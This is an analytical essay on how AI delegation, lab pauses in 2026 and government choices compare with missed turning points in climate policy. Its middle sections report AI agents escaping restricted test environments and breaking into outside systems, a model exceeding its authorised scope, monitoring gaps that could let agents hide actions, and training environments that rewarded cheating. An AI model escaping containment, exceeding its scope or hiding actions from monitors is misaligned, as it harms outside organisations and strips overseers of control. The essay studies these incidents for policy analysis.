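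These developers often challenged the agent's work, which suggests that a person can let an agent write all the code and still object to the result. They interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. About 40% of the code that agents wrote did not end up in the finished work.

Code from the sessions where agents wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that humans wrote themselves. An automated scanner counted these weaknesses, and the developers had chosen which tasks to hand over, so the comparison doesn't prove that delegation caused the difference. But it suggests that He's company could have had problems nobody had noticed yet, even though its revert rate stayed flat.

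### A change of default

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks risky ones, and people no longer approve actions one by one. An October update extended this default to most of Anthropic's other Claude apps.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with evidence that human checks had become weak. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts were probably harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions also already began with permission checks turned off.

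The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

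The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also benefits when its agents run longer without stopping. Still, if the results are even roughly right, most of the human check had disappeared before Anthropic changed the default, because people were clicking "approve" without reading. Reviewers at He's company may have been doing the same when they approved code without comment.

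This decision was much more concentrated than those in the other records. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting its abilities determine it. Here an identifiable company made that choice, had a working alternative, and collected data on the immediate risks. Like the rule-setter in the mouse experiment, it had more influence than anyone who acted under the rule.

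It was also easy to reverse. Users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, administrators can set a different default for their organisation, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. But the wider move away from human approval did not depend on Anthropic. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, already offered an automated review mode, and many Claude Code users had turned off approval prompts on their own.

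Restoring the old prompts wouldn't restore much control, because so few people read them. Reviewing plans might be a better use of human attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

### Delegation inside Anthropic

Anthropic also delegates much of its own work to Claude. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

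These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. The figures show how much work people handed over, but not who agreed to each handover or what that person could still check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the limit on the company's speed. Review was also the limit at He's company when it began to approve some changes automatically.

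Anthropic's managers could in principle give the work back to people and accept slower progress. These figures show no sign that they have, since both shares were rising.

None of this shows that Anthropic's staff have lost control of what they build. Heavy use isn't disempowerment by itself. In another usage study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and many of them may be getting more done. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that losing a skill isn't disempowerment by itself, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS can still go where they want.

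GPS is safe to depend on because travellers soon notice when it takes them to the wrong place. Depending on AI to write a company's code is comparably safe only if somebody would notice a bad change, could reject it, and could keep the business running in the meantime. Otherwise, the company's managers would still be formally in charge but would have little say over what their software did.

None of these records measures that ability, let alone whether a whole society has it. The longest covers 28 months, and most cover less than a year. They also can't test the worry about implicit alignment, which depends on whether institutions still need people.

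Companies could partly measure how far their own staff have given up checking. Anthropic's experimenters showed each tester one dangerous command and counted refusals. A company could do the same with its code reviewers by adding a known fault to a few pull requests each month and counting how many reviewers catch it before the change goes live. If the catch rate fell, managers would know that approval had become a formality in time to reduce the number of changes or hire more reviewers.

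## What companies and governments did when they could pause in 2026

In Karnofsky's dialogue, A refuses to stop because a less cautious company would go ahead. People at real AI companies said much the same in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, described a consensus that AI might soon need a slowdown but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that they had stopped part of their work, and neither had waited for a rival to promise the same.

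Both had an obvious reason. That summer, AI agents from each company had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

### What stopped and what carried on

Much of what the companies stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | What continued | How long |
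|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
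| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Tests in which agents tried to break out | 11 days, until 1 October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | Sales of existing models | At least six weeks, until January |

In August, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August under new security rules, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

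Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations and, briefly, its in-house ones, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). While its riskier training environments were off, engineers built software to detect attempts to escape from them. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the post, judges this pause smaller than OpenAI's.

The September pause began after a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training.

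OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026).

The companies made these decisions themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI delayed the original Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration". It is harder to say which people decided, since OpenAI's August post names only OpenAI as its author.

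### What it cost to stop

OpenAI writes that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. It doesn't give a dollar figure.

The effects of delay on Anthropic are easier to trace, because it was preparing to sell shares and had to tell investors about its risks. In its prospectus of 26 October, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month to a new model and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, reports these details and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding its Mythos model back from February to June.

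Investors didn't seem to mind the later delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches points out that some funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a stock index.

Gan's model of three labs gives a rough idea of how much a short pause should matter. In the model, if a lab that was level with its two rivals lost six weeks, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 31%. A two-week pause would lower its chance by less than one percentage point, and a six-month pause would bring it down to about 24%. Even if a head start counted twice as much as Gan assumed, the lab would still have about a 29% chance after a six-week pause.

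Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is consistent with the calculation, since a company that pauses for six weeks might lose first place for a while without much damage to its long-run prospects. The pauses of 2026 therefore show that a leading company can stop for weeks without serious harm. They are poor evidence about a stop of six months or a year, which is closer to what B would have needed from A.

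### Whether rivals stopped too

A company that stops alone can still change the outcome if its rivals follow, as in the assurance game. There is little sign that rivals did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, both during OpenAI's 11-day pause. In November, while Anthropic was putting off its next pretraining run, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth frontier model since mid-October, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Anthropic's proposals. Neither company waited for its rival's pause to end, but both had presumably been preparing these releases for months, so the releases don't show that either sped up to exploit a pause.

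OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations, and Anthropic reported three break-ins at the end of July. The investigation led Anthropic to stop some of its own work, though it wasn't copying OpenAI's pause.

Pausing in response to a rival's pause would also have been difficult, because outsiders learned about the pauses late and mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped in response might have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like this can be enough to make both firms afraid to stop first.

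Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the November delay. It says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It does accept that Anthropic delayed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Outside inspectors could fill this gap. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

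### Pauses with and without an alarm

A break-in at another company is hard to dispute because the victim can confirm it and engineers can trace it. Nobody has to settle a disagreement about the long-term future before turning something off. Even state legislators used the language of the field. Sponsors of state AI laws wrote in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the agents' behaviour should serve as "a warning shot to us all".

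People in the diffuse stories mostly get no such signal until late, and Christiano's reasons for expecting few warnings still apply. So one could read the events of 2026 as showing only that companies stop when their own systems embarrass them.

That reading is too narrow, because some of the stops had other causes. OpenAI delayed Astra, which had played no part in the July break-in, because tests suggested it might be able to hack well-protected systems without human help. For years, researchers had wanted companies to respond to tests this way. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

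Anthropic had paused less conspicuously in April, months before its break-ins became known. Its teams were producing training environments faster than anyone could vet them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide its thinking. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in its main training system for about a month, found problems in over 10% of them, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

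The software company studied by He and colleagues had nearly the same problem, with output growing faster than review. That company reviewed a smaller share of its code, whereas Anthropic stopped adding work until the checks could catch up. Managers can therefore make this choice without a public scandal. The repair was incomplete. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had also failed to warn it of misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed.

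Amodei says the November delay wasn't a response to an incident either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Although no new accident forced the decision, it is hard to know how much weight to give his explanation, because the company had by then been through the summer's break-ins and months of public argument about slowing down.

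All these stops dealt with dangers from the companies' most advanced models, such as agents that escape, hackers who misuse a model or thieves who steal one. None dealt with people elsewhere becoming unable to do without AI. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, the same month it reported its paused training environments, so users no longer approved each action. On 7 October it released Claude Haiku 5.5, which it said costs about 75% less to run than an earlier version, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A company can slow its most advanced research in good faith while selling cheaper models to more people, and the cheaper models may matter more to Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment.

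### A letter and an essay

To try to get the whole industry to slow down, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies also published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. The signatories included Amodei and two other Anthropic founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is less than a pause. The letter had 1,224 signatures when *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduced part of it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

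By September some company leaders wanted more done. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that industry and democratic governments govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek international coordination with China.

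Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that independent evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay too. But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

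Altman's promise was valuable because evaluators could tell rivals whether a company had stopped. But it was the easiest part of the plan to accept, since it didn't require anyone to train more slowly.

Amodei also hopes that companies will copy one another without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but objects that by staying at the front, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Copying probably works best for practices that help with recruitment and don't slow a company down much.

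### Why an agreement might be illegal

Competition law makes it riskier for companies to agree to slow down together than for one company to slow down alone. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors that limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects some joint research, would only partly protect the companies.

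On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. They treat the executives' public replies of 12 September as a large part of the alleged agreement to slow down, and argue that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, but say the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

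A company may lawfully stop alone, but stopping alone hurts it most and changes the outcome least. If several companies are in an assurance game, each needs to hear that the others will hold back, but saying so might get them sued. Public statements of intent may be safer than a contract, although the plaintiffs are challenging such statements.

Amodei had anticipated the problem. He wrote that it would help if the American government would mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements, or require the slowdown by law so that companies wouldn't have to agree to it with their rivals.

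The legal obstacle exists for good reason, since companies that agree to compete less usually do it for their own benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would be too expensive for new companies and would protect Anthropic from them. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would make the evaluator heavily dependent on the company it evaluates. The companies' interest in such rules is a reason for someone else to write them and choose the inspectors, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

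### What the government did with its power

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify safety, accept an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge, but none of these measures limits how fast anyone trains models. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the document has 308 words, sets no deadlines or penalties, and describes measures that every leading lab already had.

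Trump refused to go further. He promised not to hold the technology back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs his council on science and technology, later called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford but start-ups can't.

The President's refusal is closer to a juncture than most of the company pauses. He is an identifiable person, he had other options, and the heads of the leading companies had publicly said what they feared. His government had also shown that it could act. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the government intervened twice in five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to advanced models. But delaying a finished product is easier than supervising training, and a lasting limit on training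 would probably need Congress.

In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress for that limit. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the authority to block training or releases. Anthropic has begun by voluntarily waiting 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei still calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new step. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had no new laws on the subject, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

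China partly determines whether an American law would have settled the outcome. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's delay could erase their lead, but a few weeks' delay wouldn't. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold further talks. Either government could use the hotline to warn the other that an AI agent has escaped, but it would also need some way to inspect the other side to rely on its promise to slow down.

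## Climate policy and turning points identified afterwards

It is too early to say whether any decision made in 2026 changed the course of AI. Climate change is an older gradual harm with billions of contributors, and writers have had decades to look for moments when governments could have prevented more of it. Four well-known candidates are the Noordwijk conference of 1989, a US Senate resolution of 1997, the Copenhagen summit of 2009, and a US cap-and-trade bill that failed in 2010.

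### How to judge a missed chance

In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen define a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. A period can qualify even if nothing changes, as long as people seriously considered an alternative and rejected it. To find out how much a choice mattered, they recommend imagining only alternatives that were available, that the people in charge considered, and that lost narrowly. This rules out a global carbon tax in the 1970s, because even the economist who proposed it doubted that countries would agree to one.

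Hindsight bias makes this harder, because knowing how things turned out changes how likely the outcome seems to have been. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while people who had been told that the British won gave it a better than even chance. Knowing the result affected people's estimates even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

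Hindsight about climate change can mislead in two ways. It can make failure look more inevitable than it was, which excuses the people involved too easily. It can also make them seem more to blame than they were, because the early warnings look clearer now than they did then. Records from the time are the best protection against both errors.

### Noordwijk, 1989

In November 1989, environment ministers from more than 60 countries met in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. The Dutch government wanted them to agree to stabilise greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. According to *Losing Earth* (2018), Nathaniel Rich's history of climate politics from 1979 to 1989, most delegates arrived ready to sign. Allan Bromley, President George H. W. Bush's science adviser, made the conference drop the commitment, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union acquiesced. The final text said only that "many" countries favoured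 stabilising emissions.

The people who could have chosen differently are fairly easy to identify. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, had urged Bromley to resist. The President could have overruled Sununu, but had told his advisers to settle the matter among themselves. William Reilly, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, had argued for the other side. A few days before the conference, the Los Angeles Times' *Meeting Under a Cloud* reported that Reilly had recommended discussing a stabilisation goal with other governments and hosting talks on a climate convention. So the administration had considered a specific alternative and rejected it.

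They also had plenty of warning. Ten years earlier, scientists advising the government had predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to three degrees Celsius. James Hansen, a NASA scientist, had told Congress in 1988 that warming was already happening. Sununu, an engineer by training, knew what the experts feared, but he ran a simple climate model on his own computer and wrongly decided that Hansen's findings were "technical poppycock".

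It is less clear whether a different decision would have changed much. The ministers were negotiating a statement to guide a later treaty, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global Warming Issue Divides Conferees* (1989) counted the United States among several industrialised countries holding out. Hansard (1990) records a British minister telling Parliament the following March that the declaration required governments to consider stabilising emissions in the light of a forthcoming scientific report. Similar proposals kept coming up. After a conference in Bergen that spring, an opposition MP complained that ministers had again failed to agree to hold emissions steady, according to Hansard's *Environmental Conference (Bergen)*. The 1992 climate convention also set no binding limits for individual countries, as ADST's *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015) explains.

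Rich claims that a proposal widely endorsed at the end of the 1980s could have kept warming below 1.5°C. He means the one activists wanted at Noordwijk, which would have frozen emissions and then cut them by 20% by 2005. It was much stronger than the Dutch proposal, and keeping warming below 1.5°C would also have required decades of further cuts.

His figures can be used to estimate roughly how much warming the freeze alone would have prevented. The world emitted a little over 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1990 and 32.5 billion in 2017. If emissions rose steadily between those years, holding them at 20 billion would have avoided about 170 billion tonnes by 2017. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), 200 billion tonnes adds around 0.1°C to peak warming. The freeze would have prevented a little less than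 0.1°C by 2017, and another 0.1°C about every 16 years afterwards. Even this assumes that every country joined at once and kept its promise.

If Noordwijk was important, it was probably because even a weak agreement there might have led to a stronger one. Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist who waited outside the negotiating room, pointed out that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals also began with loopholes that governments could close later.

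### The Senate's 95–0 vote, 1997

Before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate binding limits, the US Senate resolved, in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, that the United States should not sign a treaty that bound rich countries without binding developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting.

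Any of the 95 senators could have voted no, but no single vote would have changed the result. The resolution wasn't binding, and 65 senators had sponsored it, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). Treaties need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a President who wanted one would have had to persuade most of the chamber.

The senators also knew that they were probably rejecting Kyoto. According to the Congressional Record, one of them said later that year that the chief American negotiator thought developing countries were very unlikely to be included. But some senators may have hoped for a better treaty. Robert Byrd of coal-producing West Virginia argued that a global problem required global action and hoped the vote would strengthen American negotiators, according to a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a free-market group.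 Legislators can therefore vote unanimously with quite different intentions.

The Kyoto Protocol set the United States a target of cutting emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. By about 2010, American emissions were roughly 10% above the 1990 level. Full compliance would have avoided about a billion tonnes of emissions a year, less than 2% of current world emissions. The indirect effect of the American refusal may have been larger, since other countries had less reason to accept limits while the richest one rejected them.

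The vote was also used to argue against later agreements. Twelve years later, Ben Lieberman of the Heritage Foundation wrote in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that the Obama administration should not agree to anything that violated the resolution.

### Copenhagen and the cap-and-trade bill, 2009–10

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have capped emissions from most of the economy and let companies trade permits to emit. The Senate had not acted by December, when governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol.

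At Copenhagen, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short accord that aimed to keep warming below 2°C but let each country set its own pledge. Several other governments objected, and the conference "took note" of the accord without adopting it. The leaders knew far more about the danger than Sununu had, but they had less freedom than it seemed. President Obama couldn't credibly promise more than Congress would pass, and China and India did not want binding limits on their growth.

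In 2010, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found a 14% gap between countries' pledges for 2020 and a path towards 2°C, according to a comment by Niklas Höhne and colleagues, republished by Lethal Heating (2020). The gap gives a rough idea of what stronger pledges at Copenhagen could have achieved if countries had kept them, though they might not have. By 2019, emissions were almost exactly at the level early reports had projected for 2020 if the world did nothing, according to UNEP's *From “lost decade” of climate action, hope emerges* (2019).

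The cap-and-trade bill never reached a Senate vote. Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) describes how conservative protesters confronted members of Congress in the summer of 2009, and how one proposed compromise after another collapsed that winter. Harry Reid, the Senate leader, gave up on the bill in July 2010.

People still disagree about who could have saved the cap-and-trade bill. Some environmental leaders blamed Obama for putting health care first, but Skocpol disagrees. She thinks more leadership from him probably wouldn't have made much difference, according to Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013). Others point to the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, whose Republican successor left the Democrats unable to overcome a filibuster. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* calls the failure to fight back in the summer of 2009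 a "fateful mistake". But the public would have been hard to mobilise, since more than three-quarters of people in a May 2009 poll had no idea what cap-and-trade meant, according to the Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013).

People bet on the bill, which left an unusually good record of how likely it looked at the time. *Learning from past climate policy failures* charts the prediction-market odds of an American climate law, which declined after the summer of 2009. These odds are strong evidence that people considered the law possible, and they give some support to Grist's choice of date.

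In a 2019 study, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used this market, companies' share prices and lobbying records to estimate that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. The effect is considerable, but it doesn't mean the bill would have passed without lobbying.

The bill aimed to cut the emissions it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Without it, the country's net emissions still fell by about 13% by 2019, partly because cheap gas replaced coal. So the bill would probably have reduced emissions only slightly more by then. Its cap would have mattered more later if no Congress had loosened it, because it tightened to 83% below the 2005 level by 2050.

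### The dispute over *Losing Earth*

Rich argues that the decade before Noordwijk offered an excellent chance to solve the climate problem. "Almost nothing stood in our way," he writes, "nothing except ourselves." The basic science was settled, many prominent Republicans wanted action, and oil companies had not yet begun their disinformation campaigns in earnest.

Much of the criticism was about that last word. On the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2018), in *Musing about Losing Earth*, wrote that the missed opportunity would probably be uncontroversial if Rich had not blamed human nature instead of actual humans. He quoted the journalist Emily Atkin, who accepted that people plan only so far ahead but said that the fossil fuel industry and the Republican Party had exploited this for thirty years. Kate Aronoff (2018), in *What the ‘New York Times’ Climate Blockbuster Missed*,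 objected that Rich's story illustrates American failures, not global ones.

The writer Naomi Klein, whom Gavin also quotes, doubted that the chance had existed. She described an "epic case of historical bad timing", in which governments began to discuss controlling fossil fuels just as free-market ideas were making them reluctant to regulate.

Rich's own evidence supports some of this criticism. Six weeks after Hansen's testimony in 1988, an Exxon manager urged the company to emphasise scientific uncertainty. The American Petroleum Institute set aside about $100,000 for carbon dioxide policy, enough to start a lobbying group. In October 1989, the month before Noordwijk, scientists allied with the group began to appear in the national press. The group later spent $13 million on a single advertising campaign against Kyoto, so Rich is right that industry resistance was still small in 1989.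 But the industry had faced little to resist by then. When President Clinton proposed an energy tax in 1993, the Petroleum Institute spent $1.8 million campaigning against it, and senators from both parties defeated the tax. A serious treaty in 1989 would probably have provoked the same opposition sooner.

Rich's explanation also works against his thesis. He ends by discussing theories that people can't sacrifice present convenience for future generations. If these theories are right, there was no real chance to miss. Sununu also told him that an effective treaty "couldn't have happened" because world leaders only wanted to look supportive. Sununu has an obvious interest in believing this, though many governments did later miss their own targets.

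The critics who blame oil companies and politicians make success look less likely, but they leave more room for choice than Rich does. Executives could have declined to fund the campaigns, and legislators could have ignored them. Rich's explanation, human nature, doesn't identify anyone in particular who could have acted differently.

### What delay costs

Because carbon dioxide accumulates, a temperature target roughly fixes how much the world can still emit. Suppose that amount equals 50 years of emissions at today's rate. If emissions fall by the same percentage every year, the total still to come equals one year's emissions divided by that percentage, so a cut of 2% a year is enough. If the world waits ten years to start cutting, it has 40 years' worth left and needs a cut of 2.5% a year.

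| Years of delay | Years of emissions left | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 25 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% |
| 45 | 5 | 20% |

The first ten years of delay add half a percentage point to the required yearly cut in emissions, while the last five years add ten percentage points. At some point the required cut becomes faster than any society will accept, but no row in the table marks a point of no return.

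Delay has made the required emissions cuts steeper. Höhne and colleagues calculate that if serious action had begun in 2010, cuts of about 2% a year up to 2030 would have been enough for the 2°C goal. Starting in 2020 required close to 3% a year for the same goal and more than 7% for 1.5°C. Most of the difference between 2% and 7% comes from the stricter target rather than the later start.

Emissions didn't fall, and in October 2026 UNEP concluded that the world had lost the chance to limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise above the limit). "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed," its director, Inger Andersen, said in the National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*. The best path UNEP still considers possible peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or about 5.8% a year. Countries'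 current pledges would reduce them by 11–15%.

The UN has announced that the world missed its 1.5°C warming target, but the chance to meet it wasn't lost on any particular date. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has ‘been lost’* (2026), emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024. No decision made that year ended the chance of meeting the target. Governments can still limit how far temperatures rise, but they can't get back everything they lost by waiting. A scientist quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* says that returning to 1.5°C "doesn't mean we return to the same world we left".

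A country that delays also keeps building things that are expensive to abandon. In a 2000 paper, Gregory Unruh called this carbon lock-in. Along with roads, refineries and coal plants, a country acquires engineers who know how to run them, banks that lend to them, laws written around them and voters whose jobs depend on them. Each of these makes the others harder to replace, even when a better technology exists.

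Researchers can estimate how much carbon dioxide existing fossil-fuel equipment will emit if its owners run it for a normal lifetime. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the figure at about 660 billion tonnes, or 850 billion with the plants then planned. Pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot allow about 510 billion in total. At 0.1°C of warming for every 200 billion tonnes, existing equipment alone would add roughly 0.3°C. A government can still avoid these emissions by paying owners to close plants early or forcing them to.

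### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI needed an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to give governments an independent view of what the technology can do. Such a body would help, since human influence over institutions has no agreed unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. But measuring a problem well isn't enough to stop it. Emissions grew by 1.6% a year from 2008 to 2017 while the UN Environment Programme was reporting on the emissions gap.

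Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Reuters in 2023 that AI might turn out to be a more urgent threat than climate change. He said it is easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but it wasn't at all clear to him what they should do about AI.

Governments also had longer to act on climate than they would in Christiano's 2021 story, which centres on a change that takes about three years. In the 37 years between Noordwijk and UNEP's announcement, they could reject a proposal and return to it at the next conference. In Christiano's story, a one-year delay could use up as large a share of the available time as a ten-year delay did for the climate.

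Partial efforts are also more reliably useful against climate change than in some threshold games, where a contribution is worthless if the group falls short. Each tonne of emissions a country avoids reduces warming slightly, whatever other countries do. The slower kinds of disempowerment may resemble climate change in this respect, unlike a takeover by hidden, misaligned systems, because every institution that keeps its human checks preserves some human influence.

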